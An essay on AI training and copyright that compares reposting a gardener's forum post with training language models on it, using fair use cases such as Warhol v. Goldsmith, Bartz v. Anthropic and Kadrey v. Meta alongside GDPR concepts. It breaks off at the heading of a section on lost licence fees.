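# Whether legal tests of intent and purpose can capture the moral difference between reposting people's writing and training AI on it

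## Reposting, training and what the law means by purpose

User content is text, images or other material that people post on a site or platform they do not run. Other people copy it for very different purposes. Reposting, or republication, means copying a work to show it to readers again, with or without credit. Training means adjusting a machine-learning model's numerical weights by having it predict copied text, so that it can later produce new text. Many people judge the two acts differently, though they disagree about which is worse and why. Courts and regulators also distinguish between them, often by comparing the purpose of each kind of copying. It is much less clear that those comparisons capture the moral difference.

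### One post and four events

Suppose a gardener named Ruth Hallam posts 700 words under her own name on a gardening forum. She explains how she rebuilt her vegetable beds after rheumatoid arthritis made kneeling painful, including how high she made the sides, which tools she gave up and what she grows now. Anyone can read the forum without an account.

Another gardening site reposts Ruth's piece. It copies all 700 words and shows them to every visitor, with or without her name. Ruth never charged for the post, so she loses no sales, but she may lose readers and their replies. She also loses some control over the piece. If she deletes her post a year later because she no longer wants strangers to know about her arthritis, the other site's copy stays up.

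Next a scraper, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collects the forum page for a dataset. Common Crawl, an open archive with over 250 billion pages from 17 years of crawling, is a particularly common source of training text. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, describes how developers download pages, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into subsets. This turns one post into several copies. Developers also strip out "next" buttons, counts of likes and, in some instances, the author's name, so Ruth's byline may go while the account of her illness stays. A developer's staff could open the copy, and so could anybody else if the dataset is public, but it is one page among billions and probably nobody will. Ruth keeps her readers, but she can no longer withdraw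 the post and may lose credit for it.

Then a developer trains a model on the dataset. Engineers copy the data to fast storage, and the training program makes more temporary copies as it feeds text to the model in batches. No person reads Ruth's words during training. She loses nothing she would notice that day, unless she had a claim to be asked or paid.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. To train it, software first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each a number. For every token after the first, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose Ruth wrote "I raised the beds to sixty centimetres". After "I raised the", an untrained model gives "beds" almost no probability, so the program adjusts the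 weights to make "beds" slightly more probable in that position. In symbols, training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the sum of log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all tokens x_t in the dataset. A 700-word post supplies perhaps 900 such predictions among trillions. Developers want the model to learn patterns that carry over to new text, but it sometimes also retains a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

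Months later, somebody asks a chatbot built on the model how high to make raised beds for a person who cannot kneel. The model generates an answer token by token. Usually the sentences are new and may or may not draw on Ruth's post, and the person who asked sees neither the post nor her name. Ruth loses at most a visitor who would otherwise have searched, found the forum and perhaps written back. The case is different if the chatbot searches the web before answering. Many systems do this and put the text of the top results in the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ruth's post then reaches the model as a fresh copy of the live page, even if no developer ever trained on it.

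Several organisations may share this work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) divides it into eight stages, starting with the creation of a work, and includes a loop from generation back to dataset collection, because a model's output can become training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models and released the weights, and Perplexity and Nvidia then trained them further to make their own models. For this reason the U.S. Copyright Office warns that broad references to "training" may obscure who used which data and for what purpose. Anyone who asks about the purpose of copying Ruth's post has to specify whose copying they mean.

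### What the law protects

Ruth holds copyright in her post from the moment she saves it. Under section 106 of the U.S. Code, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, only the owner may reproduce a work, prepare derivative works such as adaptations, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display the work publicly. The site that reposts her piece reproduces and displays it. The scraper's operator and the developer also reproduce it. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that building a dataset and training on it both implicate the reproduction right, even if the copies are later discarded. To make out a basic case of infringement, Ruth would have to show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of her work. Neither element depends on what the copier intended or whether anyone reads the copy. At this stage, the law therefore treats reposting and training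 in much the same way, and any legal difference between them has to come from a defence.

Ruth would also face a practical obstacle, because an American author generally has to register a work before suing over it, and hardly anybody registers a forum post. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, contrasts the average user with Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist who is suing the image-model company Stability AI. Like the average user, Andersen posts work publicly online, but she holds several registered copyrights.

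The defence that matters most is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. The U.S. Code's section 107, *Limitations on exclusive rights*, contains four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where courts tend to allow more copying from factual writing than from highly creative writing;
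3. how much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Congress left the list open and gave the factors no fixed weights. The House committee behind the provision thought no generally applicable definition of fair use was possible. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the copier has to justify the copying, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* in 2023.

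In Ruth's case, the second and third factors do little to distinguish the repost from the training, because both copiers took the whole of the same work, although courts judge the amount taken in relation to the purpose. The distinction therefore depends mainly on purpose and market effect. Lawyers call a use transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The greater the difference, the more the first factor, which covers purpose, favours the copier.

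The main European data-protection statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the European Union. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, directly or indirectly. Ruth's post is therefore still personal data without her byline if someone could work out who she is from the rest. Processing includes collecting and storing such data, so a scraper's operator can process Ruth's data without anyone reading it.

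The controller is responsible for the processing. The European Commission describes it as the company or organisation that decides "why" and "how" to process personal data, and says it must be able to demonstrate its compliance. The reposting site and the developer would be separate controllers. Each needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. Even with a legal basis, a controller may not freely use data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it, and health data such as Ruth's needs a further justification.

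Copyright and data protection law can treat the same sentence differently. If a chatbot stated that Ruth Hallam has rheumatoid arthritis, in words she never used, she would have no copyright claim, because copyright protects expression, not facts, but she might well have a data-protection claim.

### Intent, motive and purpose

Intent is the aim a person has in mind when acting, and motive is the reason for that aim. The owner of the other gardening site intends visitors to read Ruth's post, and the motive may be advertising income or sympathy for people with bad knees. The developer intends to build a capable model, for profit or out of an interest in research. The developer has probably never heard of Ruth and so has no intention towards her. Purpose is what a use is for, whatever anyone hopes to gain from it. The repost is for reading, and the training copy is for adjusting weights.

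A copier's purpose can mean either what the copier was trying to achieve or what the copier did with the work. In the Warhol case, the U.S. Supreme Court looked at what was done with the work. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, Vanity Fair paid her $400 to use it once as a reference for an illustration, which it hired Andy Warhol to make. Warhol made 16 works from the photograph. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them, an orange silkscreen, to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for the cover of a magazine commemorating Prince. Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that the silkscreen was transformative because it carried a new meaning. The Court replied that the user's subjective intent does not determine purpose, which is "an objective inquiry into what use was made". The silkscreen was used as a portrait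 of Prince in a magazine about Prince, which was a typical use for Goldsmith's photograph, and the Court decided the first fair use factor in her favour. It ruled only on the licence to Condé Nast. According to the official summary on Justia, the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

Reasons still count under this approach. The Court included "the reasons for copying" among the objective signs of a use's purpose and character, and by reasons it meant justifications. A parodist has to borrow from the original for the audience to get the joke, while a satirist with another target could often do without it. A judge can decide whether a work needed its source without finding out what the artist was thinking.

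Looking at the use doesn't settle everything either, because people can describe the same use broadly or narrowly. The Court conceded that one could describe the foundation's purpose more specifically, as portraying Prince somewhat differently from the photograph. This difficulty is sharper with training. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the goal of the initial training as a general model of language that developers can adapt to particular tasks. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) describes the aim as producing outputs that look like the training data. Ruth's post is a sample of English if training is for modelling language, but if training is for producing more writing of the same sort, the post helps produce writing that competes with it. Both descriptions fit the next-token procedure, so choosing between them takes some argument beyond how the procedure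 works.

Intent and purpose may also coincide. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for a federal appeals court that a start-up called ROSS had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. ROSS used them to train a legal search engine. The company advertised against Westlaw, and its executives hoped lawyers would switch, which was their intent. The opinion separately found that the use had "a highly similar purpose". That would have been true whatever the executives hoped, because their product helped lawyers with the same research.

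The GDPR differs again because it treats purpose as starting with someone's decision. It defines a controller as whoever decides why personal data is processed.

### Where the moral difference might lie

Someone who judges Ruth's two copiers differently may be responding to the fact that the reposting site shows the author's words to everyone, while the developer ordinarily doesn't show them to anyone. Stober and Dornis quote a court filing in which Suno, which makes music-generating models, defended its copying as part of "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public".

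The important question might instead be whether people use the copier's product in place of the author's. A repost can displace Ruth's work with her own text, while a chatbot would displace it with different text and could possibly displace the work of every other gardening writer at the same time.

Other people care about the terms of sharing. Ruth wrote for gardeners who might write back. Reposting her writing on a second gardening site keeps it fairly close to that setting, while putting it in a commercial dataset takes it further away, which could make training the more serious act. The formal terms may not match what posters assume. According to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, platforms license their users' posts to AI firms or train their own models on them. When the software company Adobe changed its terms in a way that only appeared to allow training, customers protested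 until Adobe clarified that it had no such plan.

Copiers also differ in what they intend. A friend might repost Ruth's piece to help other patients, while a spiteful former colleague might repost the same 700 words to expose her illness. A developer who gathers billions of pages has no aim that concerns Ruth in particular, but one who collected her posts to imitate her would.

A legal test tracks a moral distinction if it sorts cases as the distinction does, and for the same reason, so a test can reach the right result without tracking the distinction. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued over Meta's use of their books to train language models, and in June 2025 the judge ruled that the use was fair. If training is acceptable because no reader sees the books, then the result was correct, and part of the reasoning comes close to the moral point, since the judge found the use transformative partly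 because the books' purpose was to entertain or educate readers. But the judge also thought that such training could be unfair if it flooded the market with competing machine-made works. As the Ohio State University Libraries recount, Meta won largely because the authors had offered "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". With better evidence, the authors might have reached a jury or even won outright, although readers would have seen no more of the books.

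## The view that training differs because no reader sees the text

On one view, training a model on a piece of writing differs morally from reposting it because ordinarily nobody reads the text during training. When another gardening site reposts Ruth Hallam's piece, strangers read her sentences, and she loses her say over which audience she addresses in those words. A developer who trains a model on the piece doesn't take that say away.

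### Sag's argument

The legal form of this view is the theory of non-expressive use, meaning copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to any reader. Authors Alliance's *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024) traces the term to Matthew Sag, an Emory University law professor who noticed that courts kept approving such copying by search engines and similar tools. Sag has written about these cases since 2009, long before chatbots.

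Copyright gives an author control over original expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement. In Sag's view, this control is about communication, and it lets the author decide who delivers the expression to the public. For most of copyright's history, copying was a good sign of communication because hardly anybody printed a book except for someone to read it. A computer program, however, can copy a million pages to count their words without displaying a line. This copying does not replace the originals, because a word count will not satisfy anybody who wanted to read them. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) proposes the rule that technical copying is fair use if it does not communicate original expression to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm that outweighs this.

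The last condition means the theory isn't purely about readers, since a developer who shows the text to nobody could still lose a case because of market harm.

Sag prefers this rule to a general weighing of the public interest. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, Sag (2024) imagines a judge deciding whether AI training is good for society. The judge would have to weigh productivity and scientific research against misinformation, lost jobs and human extinction, and the ruling might depend on whether the judge put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 0.00001 per cent. The same judge might let a developer copy wildlife photographs to train software that recognises zebras, but forbid the same process for human faces. Sag thinks these concerns matter but doubts that copyright should settle them.

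### Four cases from before chatbots

Sag builds the rule from four appeals court decisions. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied the programs from Sega's cartridges and translated the machine code into a form its engineers could study. They worked out what a game needed to run on Sega's console, then wrote their own games for it. The engineers saw Sega's code, but the players who bought Accolade's games saw almost none of it. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup had to decide whether *Sega* covered AI training. He stressed that Accolade had bought the cartridges and copied them only to discover the requirements for compatibility.

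*A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) concerned Turnitin, a service that checks schoolwork for plagiarism by comparing each new submission with an archive of complete student essays. Students sued, and at least one essay carried a written objection to the terms. The company's staff did not read the archive, though a teacher might see a passage that matched a new submission. The court held that the copying was fair use.

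The next two cases came from Google's project to scan millions of library books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled their scans and let the public search them. A search returned page numbers and match counts but no text. The libraries also gave whole books to patrons whose disabilities prevented them from reading print. The court approved the search tool as transformative. Those patrons did read the authors' expression, so the court approved their access on other grounds, which shows that fair use is not limited to non-expressive use.

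In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually known as Google Books, the public could search the scans and also see "snippets", short fragments of text around the search term. Google limited how many snippets each user could see from a book so that nobody could read the book through the search tool. The court held that this was also fair use.

Only the HathiTrust search tool exactly fits the phrase "no reader sees the text". Engineers read the code in Sega, and the public read fragments in Google Books. The courts came closer to asking whether an audience received enough of the expression to use it in place of the original. Unlike a chatbot, which gives people text to read, none of the four systems wrote anything, and the search tools directed people to books.

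### Learning from a work and speaking for its author

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, reach a similar conclusion, but their test depends on the copier's aim, whereas Sag's depends on what reaches an audience. Since copyright does not cover facts and ideas, they argue, copying works only to learn from those unprotected parts should be presumed to be fair use. For example, the developer of a self-driving car copies street photographs to teach the car what a stop sign looks like and has no interest in the photographer's lighting. Lemley and Casey concede that the case is much harder if a developer wants the expression itself, for instance to train a system that makes songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

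In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) make fair learning measurable by asking whether any of a developer's training decisions substantially affected how much the model memorised. They studied Pythia, an open-source model trained on 22 datasets, with some of the better ones, including Wikipedia, repeated up to three times. One of their four measures was whether the model, given 40 tokens of a passage, predicted the next ten exactly. A judge could use such results to ask why a developer repeated certain texts and what it did to prevent reproduction. Courts could then assess the developer's aims from its engineering, without relying on what its executives say.

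The legal philosopher Abraham Drassinower offers a version that does not depend on markets. *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015) treats a work as a communicative act, something an author says to the public. Immanuel Kant argued similarly in 1785 that an unauthorised publisher wrongs an author by speaking to the public in the author's name. For Drassinower, copying wrongs an author only when the copier speaks the author's words for them. On this view, somebody who copies a text for a purely technical operation, and addresses it to nobody, does not use it as a communication, so the author has no complaint.

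This explains why reposting wronged Ruth, which lost sales cannot explain because she never charged for her post. The owner of the other site decided for her that she would tell a new audience about her arthritis. That wrongs her even if every visitor admires the piece and the forum loses no traffic. Adding her name doesn't fix this, because it only makes clearer whose speech the site has used. Training doesn't wrong her in this way, because it doesn't make her say anything to anyone.

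American copyright law starts from the copying itself, so a court can reach the result Drassinower would want only through the fair use defence, where market harm also counts.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Later it spent many millions of dollars on print books, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The company put both sets of files in a central library that it planned to keep "forever", and its engineers selected books from the library for training.

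Alsup treated the training and the library as separate uses, and found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He did so even while assuming, in the authors' favour, that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. He relied on the fact that the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had placed filtering software between its models and the public, which Alsup compared to Google's limits on snippets. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case". This is close to a pure form of the no-reader view, because it allows a model to contain a complete book as long as the text does not reach users.

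The authors argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup used the same comparison to reject this claim. People may have to pay for access to a book, he reasoned, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. When the authors predicted an explosion of competing books, Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright did not entitle authors to it. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* objects that such a market already existed, and that the ruling ignored the harm to authors from a saturated market.

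Alsup treated the books in the library differently depending on where they came from. Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and nobody outside the company received the scans. Building a library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic had argued that its copying was a "back-end step, invisible to the public", nearly the same phrase that Suno used in its defence. Alsup answered that an exciting end product does not excuse every hidden step taken to make it.

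The no-reader view cannot explain this second ruling, on the library, though it fits the reasoning about training in the same judgment fairly well. The pirated books reached no more of the public than the purchased ones did. Alsup condemned the piracy because each pirated copy displaced a sale, so his objection was about payment. He also declined to rest the ruling on the company's bad faith, because he was judging the objective use of each copy, though bad faith could still have raised the damages.

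Sag (2026) would have handled the piracy differently. *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* argues that a court should not treat acquiring books as a separate use when it is part of one training process. The court should ask, under the fourth fair use factor, whether the developer bypassed a real market for lawful access. Publishers generally did not sell digital collections for training at the time, so Sag asks whether buying and scanning millions of print books was a reasonable alternative. Anthropic later did that, which suggests it was at least possible.

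Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes this as the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026) reports that another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Claimants filed for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, which left about $3,127 per work after fees and costs. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force split that equally with their publishers by default. Several people appealed in August, which could delay payment.

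The settlement does not pay authors for training. Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page from the authors' lawyers, describes the settled claims as concerning the unlawful acquisition of books. Ruth would have gained nothing from this reasoning. Anyone could read her post for free, so a scraper's operator displaced no sale by copying it, and the settlement excluded even books with unregistered copyrights.

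### The US government's brief

The US government supported the same view of training on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department filed a brief on OpenAI's side in a federal court in New York. The New York Times, other publishers and a group of book authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft there. The brief, which the judge does not have to follow, appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

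The brief appears in *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), published by The Intercept, a news site that is one of the plaintiffs. The department argued that OpenAI copied articles so that a model could learn statistical patterns in written text, while the articles exist to entertain or educate readers. It limited this argument to training. If a model reconstructs an article and delivers it to a user, that output may not be transformative, but the department wanted the court to judge it separately. It relied on Google Books, where the court had ruled separately on the search tool, the snippets and the copies that libraries downloaded.

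Much of the brief concerns the national interest. The department warned that licence fees would threaten national security, put American companies at a disadvantage and leave the field to the few firms that could afford them. These may be good reasons for a policy, but they have no bearing on whether training wrongs an author. Sag's theory was also meant to keep such considerations out of fair use.

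Sag broadly welcomed the brief but thought it separated training from outputs too sharply. Suppose a developer releases a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels, and it reliably produces stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, plots and prose. Sag thinks it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the copying that made them possible. In Sag's view, training and output are distinct uses, but each can be evidence about the other.

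### What models learn and what users read

A use can be non-expressive in two senses. The copier may have no interest in the expression, or may benefit from it but pass none of it on. Earlier cases rarely required a choice between these senses, because Accolade wanted technical requirements and Turnitin wanted matching strings of words. Training a chatbot can be non-expressive in the second sense but not the first. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had come to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly because of their creative expression. The company was looking for "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of".

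The lawyer Jacqueline Charlesworth thinks the comparison with the earlier cases fails on this point. Charlesworth (2025) discusses Sag's theory as one of the main defences of AI training. According to a passage that the web developer Bjarnason quotes, apparently from that article, developers do not set works aside after training but incorporate them into the model and continue to exploit them for their expression.

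This is a serious problem for fair learning, since Lemley and Casey's presumption covers developers who want the unprotected parts of a work. Alsup dealt with it by saying that grammar, composition and style are themselves unprotected, however good the writing a model distilled them from. Sag's theory is less exposed because it doesn't depend on what the developer gained. Sag argues that any one text typically has a microscopic influence on the model, and that the output usually looks nothing like the text. If a chatbot writes a sentence that Ruth never wrote, it has not communicated her expression, even if the model learned something from her rhythm. That is a good answer to the charge of republication, but not to someone who thinks the developer benefited from Ruth's skill as a writer and should have asked her.

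Chatbot users do sometimes see text from the training data. In the October 2026 brief, filed in the OpenAI case in support of neither side, Sag argues that courts should measure transformation by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. Even if a model memorised only 0.001 per cent of ten trillion training tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, but Sag regards this total as mostly irrelevant to fair use. Sag thinks courts should ask whether a model ordinarily reproduces protected expression, and researchers who extract fragments with elaborate adversarial prompts have not shown that it does.

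The reply fits Google Books, where the court tolerated some leakage because the leaked text could not replace a book. But it makes the fairness of the copying depend on what happens afterwards. The ruling in Bartz relied heavily on Anthropic's filters, and a developer that releases its weights, as Meta has done with Llama, cannot make users keep the filters on. *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (Sag, 2026) therefore treats monitoring and filtering outputs as a way for developers to preserve their defence.

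Drassinower's version is harder to satisfy. A test of what a model ordinarily does suits a judgment about the developer's conduct as a whole. But if the model gives a user a paragraph of Ruth's post word for word, it has delivered her speech to a reader she did not choose, however rarely that happens. The two theories agree about a model that never reproduces its training text but can disagree about one that does so once in a million answers.

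Sag also concedes that a court could find market harm even when outputs copy no expression, if a developer extracts information from a particular source and uses it to build a direct substitute. Such a substitute could remove the incentive to produce the original. An example might be a chatbot that used the forum's posts to answer gardeners' questions in entirely new sentences, if people stopped visiting the forum as a result.

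### The comparison with human learning

The Justice Department made a comparison similar to Alsup's, using Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The department suggested that if training and its results were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published a book. Her typing made copies, so it is a better parallel to training than silent reading.

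The comparison holds for output. A novelist and a developer may both use Hemingway's short sentences, but neither may publish his stories as new work. It would be odd to treat a style as common property when a person borrows it but as Hemingway's property when software does.

It works less well for what goes into training. Reading a printed book does not involve reproducing it, while Anthropic copied each selected book so many times that it said even estimating the number would be impractical. People who make copies to learn have no general exemption. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case that Alsup discussed at length, an oil company's researchers copied scientific articles from the company library to keep at their desks. The court held that these copies infringed, although the researchers wanted them for their work. Atkinson (2025), in *Unfair Learning*, generalises the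 point, contending that every argument for excusing AI training applies at least as well to people, and that if courts accepted such an argument for people, hardly anyone would need to pay for a copyrighted work again.

The human comparison is also in tension with the theory of non-expressive use. Sag describes a 2016 essay by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, *Copyright for Literate Robots*, about how fair use law came to exempt reading by computers but not reading by people. This fits the theory, because a person who copies a book to read it receives the author's expression and a computer does not. But then the model's training is fair because it is unlike human reading. Alsup used both ideas, comparing the model to an aspiring writer while stressing that no copy reached the public. The two ideas are compatible only if the absence of a reader excuses the training copies and the comparison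 with human writers excuses the new text.

Even so, people are free to learn from Ruth's post partly because she wrote it for them, as well as because her copyright is limited. A gardener who reads it and builds beds at the same height has done what she hoped someone would do, and might write back to tell her how it went. The developer copied the post without reading it, and Ruth didn't write it with a model in mind.

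## The view that training replaces authors as republication does

Somebody who asks a chatbot how high to make raised beds may never visit the forum where Ruth Hallam answered that question. On a second view, this is what matters morally about training. People who publish their writing hope for readers, income or credit, and anyone who uses the writing without asking and gets those things in their place wrongs them. It makes little difference whether the author's own sentences or new ones drew the readers away.

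### When an answer displaces more than a repost

Suppose the other gardening site reposts Ruth's piece with her name and a link to the forum. Some visitors will follow the link, so she could gain readers, and one may write to her. A chatbot that answers from its training alone usually names nobody and gives no link. A person who gets a good answer has little reason to look further and no way of knowing that Ruth exists. On this view, training can be worse than reposting, even if the chatbot never repeats one of her sentences.

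The complaint is more serious for people who make a living from their work. One artist, who had posted art online to build a career, told the U.S. Copyright Office that anyone could take it and that unregulated AI tools were threatening "my ability to get jobs in my field". The Association of American Publishers compared unlicensed training to making authors subsidise their own competition. Competition alone wrongs nobody. If a better writer joined the forum and everyone read her instead, Ruth would have no grievance. The objection is to a competitor who built its product partly out of Ruth's work without asking or paying her.

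Some complaints about lost readers concern AI summaries in search results rather than training. Raptive, an advertising company that works with online publishers, told the Office that these summaries would replace the pages they draw on and reduce visits to them. The summaries often rely on fresh copies of live pages. A prominent link might bring back a few of those readers, but a ban on training would not.

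### Shared purpose in Warhol v. Goldsmith

American copyright law comes close to this view when courts ask whether a copy serves the same purpose as the original. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), about a silkscreen of Prince that Warhol made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. When Warhol's foundation licensed the silkscreen to Condé Nast in 2016, Goldsmith was still selling pictures of Prince. People magazine paid her $1,000 that year to use one in its memorial issue. She learned of the silkscreen only when she saw it on the cover of Condé Nast's magazine, which did not credit her.

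If a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a highly similar one, the first fair use factor will probably count against the copier unless the copying has another justification. The Court tied this test to substitution, which it called "copyright's bête noire", because a copy with the same purpose is more likely to supplant the original. The silkscreen and the photograph did not have to be perfect substitutes.

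According to the foundation, Goldsmith's photograph showed a vulnerable man, while Warhol's silkscreen showed an icon and commented on how celebrity dehumanises people. The Court accepted that a viewer could see Prince differently in the two pictures, but held that this was not enough. Most adaptations also add some new meaning. A film of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple* may change the story and win awards, but the studio still needs a licence. Warhol's soup can paintings did have a different purpose from the original, because Campbell's uses its logo to sell soup and Warhol used it to comment on consumerism. If the foundation licensed one of those paintings to a soup company as a logo, the purposes would be the same.

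Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent that Chief Justice John Roberts joined, thought this would stifle creativity. She pointed out that a magazine editor might well choose Warhol's picture over Goldsmith's for what it conveyed. The majority answered that an editor might also prefer an unauthorised sequel to the original story.

This gives authors a fairly direct argument. A chatbot's answer may be new in every sentence, but new expression was not enough to protect the silkscreen, and an answer about raised beds serves the same purpose as Ruth's post. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further, contending that generative models exist to meet "the exact same market demand" as their training data. That is too strong, since people also use the models to translate letters and fix software. The Court also judged only the licence to Condé Nast and expressed no opinion on Warhol's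 making of the silkscreens three decades earlier. Training a model is more like making the silkscreens than licensing one, so the ruling helps authors mainly if a court judges training by what the model later produces.

### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office did judge training partly in that way. Its May 2025 report treats initial training, later training and retrieval as separate uses and places them on a spectrum. *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, Kevin Madigan's paper for the Hudson Institute think tank, quotes the report's main conclusion that a developer goes beyond the established limits of fair use by making commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce "expressive content that competes with them in existing markets", especially if it obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted that training may be transformative in some cases. According to Madigan,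 it also thought courts could count lost sales, lost licensing opportunities and market dilution as market harm. Dilution means harm to authors from large numbers of competing machine-made works that copy no particular work.

The theory of dilution is recent. The legal scholar Edward Lee traces it to comments that the Office received after a call for evidence in 2023, according to Bruni's *Training on Trial*, an article on the first two rulings about training language models on books.

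The report's standing is uncertain, and judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* notes that the Office released it less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. The Office promised a final version and expected no substantive changes. None had appeared by July 2025, when HHR Art Law published *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI*, and Bruni was still citing the pre-publication version in 2026. Sag recounts that the Justice Department, in its September 2026 filing for OpenAI, called the Office's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and told the court it owed the report no deference. Perlmutter was still contesting her removal at the time.

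### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest judicial statement of the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), two days after the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors generally held the rights, and only one publisher proposed a price. Meta then found that LibGen, a pirate library, already contained most of the books that certain publishers could license, and abandoned the negotiations.

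Chhabria thought there was "no serious question" that training on the books was highly transformative, since people use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write code. Several of the plaintiffs had used language models to find recipes or get tax advice. But Chhabria considered market harm more important than purpose, so even a highly transformative use could fail to qualify as fair use. In earlier cases, a copier with a new purpose had usually done little harm to the original's market, because it tended to serve a separate one. Bruni argues that this pattern holds less well for AI training, because a model can have a new purpose and still displace the works it was trained on.

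Chhabria reasoned that a reader who buys a machine-written romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the machine copied none of the human author's sentences. A single similar novel would do that author little harm, but a language model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He therefore rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, which the Bartz ruling had relied on.

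He expected the damage to be uneven. Agatha Christie's books would probably keep selling, but a new writer like her might never get noticed. News and "books about how to take care of your garden" would be vulnerable because readers care less about who wrote them.

The authors lost because they had hardly argued any of this. Their complaint did not mention dilution, and they later relied on a few pages in an expert's report about AI-generated books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least in the short period he examined. Chhabria set out what the authors had left unproved:

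- that Llama could write such books, or soon would be able to;
- that the machine-written books competed with theirs, for instance with Sarah Silverman's comic memoir;
- that this competition took a meaningful number of sales, or was likely to;
- that the threat was greater because developers could train on copyrighted books than it would be if they couldn't.

The last point may be the hardest to prove. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also flood the market, so the authors would have to isolate what the copyrighted books added. The cleanest evidence would compare sales of the model's writing with sales of writing from a second model trained without those books, which only a developer could easily produce. But Chhabria pointed to evidence that books improve a model's creativity and its handling of long texts, which suggests there is a difference to measure.

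He nevertheless predicted that authors with better evidence would often win. That prediction binds nobody, and the ruling itself covers only the thirteen plaintiffs.

This theory fits the replacement view better than the no-reader view does, but imperfectly. Chhabria suggested that training for nonprofit medical research might be fair despite some dilution. Losing readers to a charity's model harms an author as much as losing them to Meta's. The benefit to patients may justify that harm but doesn't reduce it.

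### Lost licence fees

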